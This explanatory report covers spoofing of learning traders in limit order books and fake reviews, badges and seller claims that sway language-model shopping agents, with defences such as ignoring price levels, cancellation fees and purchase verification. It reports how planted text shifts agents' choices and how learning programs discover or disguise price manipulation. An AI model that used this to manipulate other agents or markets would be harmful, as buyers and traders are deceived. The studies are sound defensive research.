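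A trader who ignored the book would lose useful information. In the same data, buyers in a hurry for Apple shares arrived about nine times as often when the book was buy-heavy as when it was sell-heavy. Some of this is circular, because those buyers include traders reacting to the imbalance itself, but the imbalance still helps anyone who needs to trade in the next second. Fabre and Challet (2025) aim to use similar predictions to detect spoofing in real time. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, they trained a neural network on individual orders from cryptocurrency exchanges to predict price movements from the size of new orders and their distance from the best price.

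Completed trades can mislead a market too, even though nobody can cancel them. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market in which small trades move the price almost as much as large ones. With their parameters, buying one unit in each of ten steps raises the price about eight times as much as selling all ten units at once lowers it. A trader can profit from this difference by buying and selling the same number of units in the right pattern. Their reinforcement-learning program found profitable patterns without being given a model of how prices respond to trades. When prices were moderately volatile, it beat a method that was given the correct equations and estimated only their parameters from the same amount of data. That method did better in calm markets, and neither found a way to manipulate the price in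 very volatile ones.

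## Ways to make order-book traders harder to spoof

A cancellation is weak evidence that an order was a spoof, because although successful spoofers always cancel, traders cancel most other orders too. Suppose that one order in ten is a spoof, that spoofers cancel all of theirs, and that traders as a whole cancel 95% of their orders, as on Nasdaq. Out of every 1,000 orders, traders then cancel 950, of which 100 are spoofs. A cancellation therefore raises the chance that an order was a spoof only from 10% to 100/950, or about 10.5%. It also comes late, because other traders may have raised their bids while the order was standing.

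Spoofing is easier to detect in a longer record of actions. Byrd's recogniser, for example, detected it from sequences of 20. But spoofers can adapt to being watched. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which an order-placing program learned both to spoof and to disguise its spoofing as ordinary market making. Other defences don't depend on identifying the spoofer. Traders can change what they learn from the book, and exchanges can change what the book shows or what it costs to cancel an order.

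### Ignoring one price level

In the simulated market of Wang and colleagues, the spoof order sits one tick behind the best bid, at the second price level in the book. The researchers built a learning trader that omits one chosen price level, on both sides of the book, from its memory. They tested it in markets with 64 ordinary traders and a manipulator who buys when the price is low, then either spoofs or waits, and sells when the price is high.

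The table shows average payoffs in three of these markets. The learners' payoffs come from runs without spoofing, so they show how much learners lose by ignoring honest orders. The manipulator's payoffs come from runs against learners that use the whole order book.

| | Small shocks | Medium shocks | Large shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning trader** | | | |
| Reads the whole book | 658 | 655 | 649 |
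| Ignores the best quotes | 650 | 645 | 641 |
| Ignores the second level | 658 | 655 | 649 |
| **Manipulator** | | | |
| Spoofs behind the best bid | 525 | 356 | 295 |
| Spoofs behind the second-best bid | 494 | 312 | 264 |
| Spoofs behind the third-best bid | 488 | 299 | 268 |
| Does not spoof | 483 | 295 | 253 |

Learners can ignore the second level of the order book at no measurable cost, whereas ignoring the best quotes costs them between 8 and 10. The best quotes show the prices at which someone can trade now, while the genuine orders just behind them are mostly small and untested. When the spoofer was active, learners who ignored the second level earned significantly more than those who read it, and the spoof hardly moved the price.

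A spoofer who notices this can move the false order, but the other positions are less profitable. With medium shocks, spoofing adds 61 to the manipulator's profit when the false order sits behind the best bid, 17 behind the second-best, and 4 behind the third-best, even though these learners still read every level. In all three markets, moving back one level cuts the gain from spoofing by about three-quarters.

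The defence is narrower than these figures suggest. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) notes that real spoofers often place orders at several price levels within milliseconds. A trader who ignores one level would still read the spoof orders at the others. Ignoring only the third level also did not hurt the trader in the simulation, but Wang and colleagues did not test a trader that ignored several levels at once. The second level may also hold more information on a real exchange, where honest orders come in all sizes, than it does in the simulation.

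### Adjusting the price instead

Wang and colleagues also tried leaving the trader's memory intact and shifting the price it calculates by a random amount. Shifting the price in the trader's own favour would hedge against false information, but it usually reduced profits. It worked better to shift the price in the other party's favour. For example, a buyer that calculates a price of 99,950 might bid anything from 99,950 to 99,960.

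This generosity is profitable because the original calculation includes only the profit on the current unit, but a trader who completes that trade sooner can return to trade another. More trades also add to the learners' honest evidence. When the learners used these offsets, the false rise in prices still occurred but faded faster.

The next table gives the 64 traders' total surplus in the market with small shocks. In each row, all the traders use the same strategy and remember the last two trades.

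| Strategy | No spoofing | Spoofing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole book | 41,656 | 41,347 | 309 |
| Ignore the second level | 41,737 | 41,737 | 0 |
| Offset of up to 10 | 42,595 | 42,560 | 35 |
| Both | 42,599 | 42,598 | 1 |

Each surplus has a margin of error of about 45, so the loss of 35 could be chance. Offsets gave less protection in the market with large shocks, where spoofing cut the highest surplus the researchers found in equilibrium from about 42,200 to 41,840. When traders there could combine offsets with ignoring a level, it fell only from about 41,970 to 41,880. The researchers conclude that offsets generally make learners more profitable, ignoring a level makes them robust, and the combination does both.

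Traders may not adopt the protection even when it is free. In the small-shock market with a spoofer, the search found four equilibria when traders could choose whether to ignore a level. In two of them, everyone ignored the second level, and in the other two, everyone kept reading it and lost surplus to the spoof. No trader could gain by being the only one to stop reading it, because they would still have to trade at prices raised by everyone else's false beliefs.

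### Hiding part of the book from everyone

An exchange can make spoofing harder by hiding part of the order book. Wang and colleagues simulated a version of this they call cloaking, in which the exchange hides the best few price levels on each side of the book but still reports every trade immediately. A spoof order has to be visible to mislead anyone, so the spoofer must place it further from the best price, where it has less effect. The spoofer also can't see how many genuine orders are ahead of the spoof order, which makes it harder to cancel before it trades.

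Hiding levels also deprives honest learners of the information in them. The table shows the ordinary traders' total surplus in equilibrium and, in brackets, how often the manipulator chose to spoof. A range means the search found several equilibria for that market.

| Levels hidden | Small shocks | Medium shocks | Large shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41,790 (always) | 41,750–41,780 (always) | 41,710 (always) |
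| 1 | 41,950 (never) | 41,890–42,030 (0–71%) | 41,190–41,590 (never or always) |
| 2 | 41,890 (never) | 41,820 (90%) | 41,210 (always) |
| 4 | 41,660–41,670 (0–8%) | 38,920–41,770 (0–62%) | 39,680 (never) |

Hiding one level left the traders better off than an open book with a spoofer when shocks were small or medium, but worse off when shocks were large, even in the equilibrium where the manipulator gave up spoofing. An order that emerges from the hidden part of the book is already old, so it may mislead learners if the security's value moves quickly. When the exchange hid four levels in this large-shock market, all the traders stopped learning from the book. There was then nobody to spoof, but surplus was about 2,000 (nearly 5%) lower.

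Hiding levels also reduces surplus when nobody is spoofing. In the small-shock market without a spoofer, hiding one level lowered surplus from 42,225 to 41,948 in the better of two equilibria, a loss of 277, compared with a gain of 155 when a spoofer is present. If the exchange cannot tell in advance when a spoofer will appear, hiding the level raises average surplus only if one is present at least 64% of the time. With medium shocks the loss was smaller, between 56 and 155, which makes the case for hiding a level stronger.

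A spoofer can probe for the hidden prices by placing a one-unit bid slightly above the visible ones. If this reveals a hidden bid, the spoofer withdraws the probe and places the false order just behind that bid. Wang and colleagues found that probing could earn the spoofer more than the ordinary profit, but usually only with several attempts per time step. In the medium-shock market with one level hidden, a spoofer who started with price increments of one tick needed between five and nine attempts. Larger increments required fewer attempts but caused more accidental trades. The researchers conclude that the effort and risk generally outweigh the gain. In their model, however, a probe costs nothing unless it trades, so part of the deterrent is the suspicion that so many cancelled orders would attract on a real exchange.

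### Charging for cancelled orders

A fee for cancelling orders would raise the cost of spoofing. In the opening example, the spoofer stood to gain $90 and risked $60, so a fee of just over $30 for cancelling the 50,000 shares, or about 0.06 cents per share, would make the spoof unprofitable.

The fee would fall heavily on market makers, because they cancel far more orders than they trade. If a market maker cancels 19 orders for each one of the same size that trades, the fee comes to about 1.1 cents per share traded. On a stock with a one-cent spread, it earns at most half a cent per share for buying slightly below the middle price or selling slightly above it, so it would have to widen its spread or leave the market. Wang and colleagues cite both advocates of cancellation fees and critics who warn that such fees could discourage market makers and slow a market's recovery from a crash.

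Several exchanges have tried a milder version, which charges firms that send many orders for each trade they complete. The Milan exchange introduced one on 2 April 2012, reportedly at the request of Italy's market regulator. The regulator's head told the Italian senate that sudden cancellations could give a misleading picture of the book's depth and make manipulation easier. A firm that sent more than 100 orders per trade in a day paid one cent for each extra order, rising to 2.5 cents above 1,000 orders per trade, up to €1,000 a day. Before the fee, only seven of perhaps 90 member firms had averaged more than 100 orders per trade.

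In *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, Friederich and Payne (2015) compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar ones from other eurozone countries, two months before and after the change. Relative to the other stocks, the value of orders waiting at the best quotes in the Italian stocks fell by about 20%, and the value across the best five levels fell by about 30%. Spreads did not change, but a trade moved the price about 45% further. Including the other electronic venues where the stocks traded made little difference, so the missing orders had not simply moved there.

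Friederich and Payne argue that most of the missing orders were genuine rather than spoofs, because depth also dropped at the best quotes and prices became easier to move. Removing orders that were never available to trade should not have made trades more expensive. The genuine orders probably disappeared because the fee fell on fast market makers, who must keep revising their orders as news arrives to avoid trading at outdated prices.

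In *Curbing the growth of stock trading?*, which examined the Italian market from 2011 to 2013, Capelle-Blancard (2017) concluded instead that the fee had no meaningful impact on liquidity or volatility. Friederich and Payne's matched comparison is good evidence of a change in the months around the fee, but it doesn't show how long the change lasted.

Oslo's exchange introduced a more selective fee in September 2012. It charged 0.05 kroner for each order message beyond 70 per completed order in a month, but did not count orders left unchanged for more than a second, or changes that improved an order's price or size. When the price moves, a market maker who shifts both of its quotes improves one and worsens the other, so at most half of its changes count towards the limit. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that the heaviest users sent fewer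 orders per trade after the fee, while depth, spreads and volatility did not worsen. They contrast this with Canada, where a 2012 charge on orders as well as trades led market makers to reduce their activity, and spreads rose by 9%.

Oslo's exemption for orders that last a second is close to a minimum order lifetime, except that a trader can pay to cancel sooner, which a strict minimum would forbid. Either rule pushes a spoofer to leave false orders up longer, which gives other traders more chance to fill them, as they did with the slower spoofer's bids in Gu and colleagues' simulation. But a market maker faces the same risk whenever news breaks, since it can't withdraw a price that has just become wrong. A one-second lifetime may be expensive for market makers in a stock that reprices many times a second, though it may be harmless in a quiet one.

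These studies measured liquidity and trading activity, so they can't show how much spoofing the fees prevented. The design of the fees suggests they may have prevented little. Both Milan and Oslo charge by the number of orders, not their size, so a false order for 50,000 shares counts the same as an honest order for 100. A spoofer who places a few very large orders and completes some real trades could stay below either limit. A charge that grew with order size would target spoofing better, though it would also fall on honest traders who cancel large orders.

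### Which orders move the price

A trader who wants to discount doubtful orders needs to know which ones could be worth faking. Fabre and Challet studied this in the bitcoin-dollar and ether-dollar markets on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. They trained a small neural network on a million orders from the first three days of December 2022 to predict how far the price would move in the next second. Its inputs were the current spread and summaries of recent orders and trades that gave more weight to orders that were larger, newer and closer to the middle price.

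The researchers then added imaginary orders to real moments in the data and recorded how the prediction changed. Large buy orders generally raised the predicted price, and large sell orders lowered it. The effect grew with the order's size and shrank with its distance from the best price. It was strongest for orders of $50,000 or more within a few basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the best price. For bitcoin, large sell orders still had a significant effect 10 basis points away. Bitcoin orders also changed the predicted price of ether more reliably than ether orders changed the predicted price of bitcoin, so a spoofer could place the false order in one market and the real one in another.

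These are predictions, and they came from only ten sampled moments for each combination of size and distance. Honest traders may place large orders because they expect the price to rise, and the network would learn that link even if the orders themselves didn't move the price. The results therefore show what a program trained on this data would predict after seeing a false order, but they are weaker evidence of how far the price would actually move.

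To find possible spoofs, Fabre and Challet imagined a spoofer who wants to sell $100 of bitcoin at the best asking price, and asked whether a given buy order on the other side of the book would lower that trader's expected costs. The calculation includes the chance that the $100 sale goes through, the chance that someone fills the large buy order, the price at which the spoofer would then have to resell, and the exchange's fees. They flagged the order as suspicious if it would save the trader money, and treated sell orders the same way.

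The test flagged about 7% of all 88 million orders from 4 to 7 December 2024, and about 31% of the 8.6 million worth at least $4,500. The table compares these large orders.

| Large orders | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | $25,291 | $15,980 |
| Average distance from best price (basis points) | 7.45 | 4.06 |
| Average price move in the next second (basis points) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
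| Share at the best price | 0% | 4.2% |

The 31% is the share of large orders that could have served as profitable spoofs, whether or not they were. The data do not identify traders, so the researchers could not check whether the sender of a flagged order also had a real order on the other side. Some flagged orders look suspicious because they arrive in bursts of similar round-number sizes at several price levels, but an honest market maker may also place orders at several levels. The model was also trained on prices two years older than the orders it was used to evaluate.

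Fabre and Challet's test flagged no large orders at the best price, which they take as evidence that spoofers rarely operate there. This inference is partly circular, because the test counts the risk of being filled as a cost and so tends not to flag orders at the best price. But the conclusion fits other evidence, including a Korean study they cite that found spoof orders deep in the book.

### Weighting orders by their chance of trading

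The spoofer's calculation suggests a rule for the receiver. An order far from the best price is safe to fake because it will probably never trade. A trader could therefore multiply each order's size by an estimate of its chance of trading, and learn from the result:

weight of an order = size × chance that it trades

If traders weighted each order's size by its chance of trading, a bid for 200 units with a 1% chance would count as two units, as would a bid for four units with a 50% chance. A spoofer could still gain influence by moving the false order closer to the best price, but would run a greater risk of it trading. This rule is more flexible than ignoring a fixed price level, and it would also apply to orders spread over several levels.

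The earlier example of a misled buyer shows how strong the discount has to be. The 20 false bids cut the estimated chance that a bid of 98 would succeed from 10/15 to 10/35, so the buyer bid 100 instead. Suppose the buyer gives each false bid a weight of 2% and leaves the rest of its memory unchanged. The 20 failures then count as 0.4 of a failure, so the estimate is 10/15.4, or 65%, and 98 is again the better bid. At a weight of 5% the two bids are equally good, and at any higher weight the spoof still works.

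An order's chance of trading is hard to estimate because it depends on how quickly the sender can cancel as well as on the order's position in the book. The spoofer in Wang's market reacts instantly, so its orders never trade, but a receiver judging by position alone would give them some weight. A false bid can also distort the estimates for other orders. If it makes a price rise look likely, genuine bids seem less likely to trade, so the receiver gives them less weight.

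The rule would also discard some honest information. Fabre and Challet describe a 2022 model by Tao and colleagues in which price levels deeper in the book sometimes contributed more to predicting the next price move than nearer ones. And the manipulating algorithm studied by Cartea and colleagues would largely escape the discount, because it places its large order at the best bid.

No one appears to have tested this weighting in a trader that learns from the order book. Fabre and Challet's network predicts prices and flags orders but doesn't trade. The closest example is Wang's learners, which ignored the second level of the book, giving it zero weight and every other level full weight. Speed need not prevent a proper test, because Fabre and Challet could evaluate an order in less than 100 microseconds. The test would have to let the spoofer change the size, position and timing of its orders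 in response to the rule, because testing against a simple spoofer can make learning traders look safer than they are.

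## Product reviews and badges read by shopping agents

Someone who writes a fake product review usually risks even less than a trader who places a spoof order, because a review doesn't commit its writer to anything. Language-model agents that shop for people must decide how much to believe reviews, star ratings, badges and sellers' claims.

### What the agent reads

A shopping agent receives a listing as a screenshot, web-page code or plain text. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) used plain text. In one of its prompts, the model has to recommend one of two pairs of wireless headphones. Both cost $129.99 and are rated 4.4 out of 5 in 4,400 ratings. Their descriptions give the same battery life, weight and accessories, but one ends with this sentence: "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers."

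Several parties produce the contents of a product page. Customers, or people posing as customers, supply the star rating and the number of reviews. The seller writes the description and may pay for a "sponsored" position. The shop awards badges such as "Overall Pick". All of this reaches the model in a single prompt, where a claim about 10,000 customers has the same form as the battery life.

Researchers randomly change items on the page and record how a language model's choices change, because the model, unlike the learning traders in Wang's market, has no belief formula they can inspect.

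### Ratings and badges in a mock shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product types, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 pages from real Amazon listings. They shuffled the positions, changed the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and low-stock tags at random. Three models, all since superseded, chose one product from a screenshot of each page. Since the tags were random, tagged products were on average no better than the others.

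The table shows how each change affects a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for review counts and low stock come from applying the researchers' fitted model to the same product.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
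| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Low-stock notice | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The low-stock notice had a statistically significant effect only on Gemini. The pattern was similar when the agents read a plain text list instead of a screenshot.

A rating advantage of a tenth of a star would let a seller charge about a quarter more without losing sales when the shopping agent was Gemini, a third more when it was Claude and two-thirds more when it was GPT-4.1. Yet a gap that small is often due to chance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the average ratings of two equally good products with 45 reviews each will differ by more than a tenth of a star more than half the time. The fitted model estimates one effect for ratings regardless of the number of reviews, so it can't show whether the agents gave the gap less weight when it was based on few reviews.

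The agents were also inconsistent. When one of several otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time. Position on the page explains some of these failures. For both models, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price, and telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced this effect.

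*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in a system called ABxLab. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in its cart. For 15 of the models, having the higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 21 to 81 percentage points. For 30 people choosing between the same pairs, the effect was 5 points, which could have been due to chance. The size of the difference in ratings had little effect on the models' choices, so a seller may need only a slightly higher rating to win the sale.

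### What a seller's sentence is worth

The ABxLab researchers also inserted one of ten lines under a product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that Wirecutter, a product-review site, had named it a top pick. They tested this on ordinary pairs of products, pairs with the same rating, and pairs with the same rating and price. The table shows the added line's effect in percentage points.

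| Who chose | Ordinary pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 44 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 34 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 22 | 53 |
| o3 | 8 | 19 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| People | 10 | – | – |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but their figures don't support this for the added lines. People saw only ordinary pairs, so only those pairs allow a fair comparison, and in them the lines swayed nine of the 17 models less than they swayed people. Some of the lines also gave good reasons to buy, such as free shipping or a second item free.

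The effect grows from left to right, which suggests that the models often used the line to break a tie. Buecheler and colleagues designed their audit to separate tie-breaking from stronger influence. They added a sentence to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point measures what the sentence is worth. These are the most recent figures, from tests run in the summer of 2026, but none of the models was among the strongest then available. One of them, Jev, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

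| Sentence added to the headphones | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number printed on the housing | 2.0% | ≤0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | ≤0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
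| #1 best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" (other product: 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 9.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the product with the printed serial number, and it almost always chose the best-seller. But it gave up the serial number for a cheaper alternative when the price difference was about 2%, and gave up the best-seller only when the difference was about 13%, or $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. The large effects in ABxLab's matched pairs may therefore be weak evidence of whether a seller could use a sentence to sell a worse or more expensive product. The ordinary pairs are better evidence, and in those the effect was still about 30 points for several models.

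The percentages in the table are rough. They come from six pairs of headphones, and rewording the question moved some of GPT-4o's larger percentages by up to eight points. They also depend on how strongly a model responds to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-seller at more than twice the price, but it hardly responded to price. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responds strongly to price, so its low percentage for the expert recommendation doesn't mean the recommendation had no effect.

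### Which responses are sensible

An agent should give a sentence weight only if it is more likely to appear on a good product than on a bad one. By that test, the models gave the serial number about the right weight. They were also right to treat "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers" alike. The last row of the table shows a clear mistake. GPT-4o would accept a 22% higher price when told "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than when told "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", though both report the same fact.

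Claims about sales and experts are harder to judge because they would be informative if they were true. A product with 100,000 buyers probably isn't terrible. But the seller of a bad product can make the same claim for free, and has an incentive to do so unless a penalty for false descriptions deters it. If all sellers make the claim, its likelihood ratio is 1. The models did respond to the content of the claims. On a coffee machine, a recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6% to GPT-4o, and one from audio experts 1.9%. But a dishonest seller can name the right kind of expert as easily as an honest one.

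A user can switch some of these responses off. In the ABxLab experiments, the added lines lost nearly all their effect when agents were told that their user didn't trust expert recommendations. Agents told that the user valued such recommendations followed the line almost every time and mostly ignored price and rating. This comes close to making the user choose between ignoring expert recommendations and trusting them fully, and an agent that ignores them also discards a genuine Wirecutter recommendation.

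The shop's own "Overall Pick" badge deserves more weight, since a seller can't simply type it into a description. How much more depends on how the shop awards it. If the badge is based on ratings and sales, fake reviews can help a product win it, and an agent that counts both the rating and the badge counts the same reviews twice. The "Sponsored" tag is the only signal in the mock shop that sellers normally have to pay for, and the agents treated it as a slight negative.

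Preferring higher ratings is sensible if the reviews behind them are honest. An agent might hope to check this by reading them.

### Judging a review by its text

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether people and language models could tell real product reviews from generated ones. They used 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 written by OpenAI's o1, which they told to include typos and slang and to vary the length. A group of 288 UK adults judged whether each review was real and got 50.8% right, about the same as chance. Seven language models judged every review three times and got between 36% and 50% right.

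| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Real reviews judged real | 66% | about 83% |
| Generated reviews judged real | 64% | about 91% |

A person's verdict of "real" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, so it is almost no evidence that a review is real. The models' ratio was about 0.91, so their verdict of "real" was, if anything, weak evidence that a review was generated. Grok-3 called every review real, and o1 recognised its own work once in 75 attempts. The models still rated their certainty at 86% on average. They tended to trust longer reviews, while people were suspicious of glowing ones.

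The test used only 50 reviews, and its models date from early 2025, so a newer model, or one trained for the task, might do better. Meng and colleagues cite one earlier study in which a specially trained detector worked well, and others in which detectors failed on text from unfamiliar models.

Even a perfect detector of generated text would not reliably identify fake reviews, because an honest customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up a review and a dishonest one may write every word by hand. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) describes how earlier research similarly confused a text's origin with its truthfulness. Classifiers could tell false reviews by recruited participants from supposedly truthful Amazon reviews. But they did almost as well when the participants' reviews were truthful too, so much of their apparent success at detecting lies probably came from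 recognizing the source of the text.

Brett Hollenbeck, an economist who studies the trade in fake reviews, told Nautilus that fakes are hard to spot because their writers have a strong financial incentive to get past Amazon's filter. Paid reviewers can learn to avoid any clue in the text that an agent looks for. Making reviews expensive to post may be a better defence.

### Reviews that require a booking

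*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared the reviews of 2,931 American hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia in 2011. Anyone could post a review on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. A fake review on Expedia therefore cost at least one night's stay, and the site could use the credit-card payment to identify who was behind it.

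The researchers asked which kinds of hotels did unusually well or badly on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia. Comparing the average hotel ratings, 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, would mislead because the sites' users may have different tastes. The researchers expected more faking by independent hotels with small owners, which have less to lose than large chains. A fake review helps one hotel, but getting caught can hurt every hotel in a group. After an executive at an Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor also removed reviews of other hotels in the same group.

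The results matched this expectation. The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, 37 of them with five stars. The researchers estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to such an independent hotel had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel.

These estimates assume that users of the two sites like independent hotels equally. They also measure only the difference between kinds of hotels, so the total number of fakes could be higher. The study can't separate the effect of the room price from the effect of losing anonymity, which raises the chance of detection. Still, it is good evidence that sellers fake fewer reviews where they have more to lose.

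### Reviews bought with a refund

Amazon marks a review as a "Verified Purchase" if the reviewer bought the product there. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) describes how sellers get this badge on fake reviews. A seller advertises a product in a private Facebook group. A member finds it on Amazon by searching for keywords, buys it, waits about ten days and posts a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid the reviewer extra, $6.24 on average.

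In 2020 the researchers found about 23 such groups on a typical day. On average, each group had 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews per day. Their research assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews.

The refund makes a fake review more expensive, but not prohibitively so. Take a $25 product that costs $15 to make. The seller loses about $19.40 on each bought review: the $15 unit, $2.00 in commission to Amazon, about $1.64 in sales tax and $0.73 in PayPal fees. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales.

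If the same $25 product cost $20 to make, a bought review would cost $24.40 and each sale would earn only $3, so the seller would need 8.1 extra sales to cover the review. He and colleagues point out that a product that is cheaper to make may also be worse. If so, the seller of the worse product pays less for each fake review and earns more from each customer fooled. This is the reverse of Spence's job market, where education is easier for more productive workers to get.

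After sellers began buying reviews, their products received about twice as many reviews a week, and the average rating in those reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. The products also sold better and appeared higher in search results, though the rise in ratings faded within two to four weeks. To check that the reviews caused the extra sales, the researchers used a short period when Amazon deleted large numbers of reviews. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the deletions didn't get the usual boost in reviews, and they sold less well than products whose bought reviews stayed up.

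When sellers stopped buying reviews, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many buyers felt misled. Amazon deleted about half of these products' reviews, but it took more than 100 days on average, and an agent might have read them many times by then.

An agent that simply picks the highest rating may favor products whose sellers advertise for reviews. When the sellers first advertised, these products averaged 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, although earlier purchases may account for some of the difference.

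### Correcting a star rating

If an agent knew what share of a product's reviews were bought five-star ones, it could remove them:

honest average = (displayed average − 5 × bought share) / (1 − bought share)

A product that displays 4.5 stars and bought 40% of its reviews has an honest average of (4.5 − 2)/0.6, or about 4.2. Other shares give very different answers for the same 4.5 stars:

| Bought share | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
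|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest average | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Small corrections to a rating matter when agents are as sensitive as those in the mock shop. Going from 4.17 to 4.5 stars would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 36% with Claude Sonnet 4, 40% with Gemini and 64% with GPT-4.1, if the fitted model of Allouah and colleagues holds over a gap this wide.

The agent usually doesn't know what share of the reviews were bought, and reading more reviews won't reveal it. Chance typically moves an average by about 0.12 stars with 100 reviews and by only about 0.01 with 10,000. But if the bought share could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, the average of the honest reviews could be anywhere from 4.2 to 4.5 with either number of reviews. The receiver in Cheng and Hsiaw's model faces the same problem.

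A large number of reviews makes the average more expensive to inflate. If a product has 45 honest reviews averaging 4.17 stars, the seller needs to buy 30 five-star reviews to raise the average to 4.5. At $19.40 each, they cost about $580, which the seller recovers with 73 extra sales. With 4,500 honest reviews, the seller would need to buy 3,000, for about $58,000.

Assuming that every seller bought the same share of its reviews would not help an agent compare products. If 40% of each product's reviews are bought five-star ratings, removing them lowers an average of 4.5 to 4.17 and an average of 4.3 to 3.83, which keeps the order the same and widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.33. The discount has to differ between products. For example, if all the reviews of the 4.3 product are honest, the 4.5 product is better only if its seller bought less than about 29% of its reviews.

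The timing of a product's reviews offers some evidence of whether the seller bought them. On Amazon, weekly reviews suddenly doubling while ratings rise fits the pattern of bought reviews, though a successful advertising campaign might also bring in many reviews. An agent could also give less weight to reviews less than 100 days old, since Amazon may not yet have removed the fakes among them, but this would hurt honest newcomers. Even the products in the Amazon study had a median age of only 156 days when their sellers were first seen buying reviews, so many would have had just a few weeks of reviews older than 100 days.

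Reviewers' other activity may be better evidence of paid reviews than the text they write. The paid reviewers interviewed for *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) belonged to six Facebook groups on average, so the same people are likely to review several products whose sellers buy reviews. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) therefore looks for these sellers by examining the links between products and reviewers instead of the text. Amazon can see all of those links, but a shopping agent that reads a single product page can't.

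### How much weight a verified purchase deserves

Verification raises the cost of a fake review from perhaps a couple of dollars to about the cost of making and selling the product. An agent should therefore give a verified review more weight than an unverified one, but not full weight. Besides refunds, *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* lists other ways to get around verification that journalists have found. Companies send products to random addresses that they have registered with Amazon accounts, and sellers take over the reviews of other products.

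A higher product price doesn't make a verified review more trustworthy. A seller who buys reviews by refunding the purchase pays more for each review when the product is expensive, but also earns more from each extra sale, so the price cancels out in the calculation by He and colleagues. The number of extra sales a bought review must bring in to break even depends on the seller's profit margin, which the agent usually can't see.

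Ignoring unverified reviews can lose more accuracy than it gains. The hotels in the 2014 study had an average of 120 unverified reviews on TripAdvisor and 42 verified ones on Expedia. Suppose that honest guests on both sites would rate a hotel alike, with the same standard deviation of 1.2 stars. Chance would then typically shift the Expedia average by 0.19 stars and the TripAdvisor average by 0.11. Seven fake five-star reviews would raise a typical TripAdvisor average by about 0.09, for an overall error of about 0.14, which is still less than Expedia's. The Expedia average would be more accurate only if about a dozen or more of the 120 TripAdvisor reviews were fake. Counting unverified reviews at a reduced weight could be more accurate than either ignoring them or counting them fully.

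Purchase verification protects better against fake negative reviews than against fake positive ones. A seller who buys a five-star review of its own product gets most of the product's price back from Amazon, but for a verified one-star review of a rival's product, it has to pay the full price, most of which goes to the rival. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* reports that the Amazon sellers observed in the Facebook groups bought only positive reviews. On TripAdvisor, where posting a fake complaint required no booking, Mayzlin and colleagues found signs of both fake positive and fake negative reviews.

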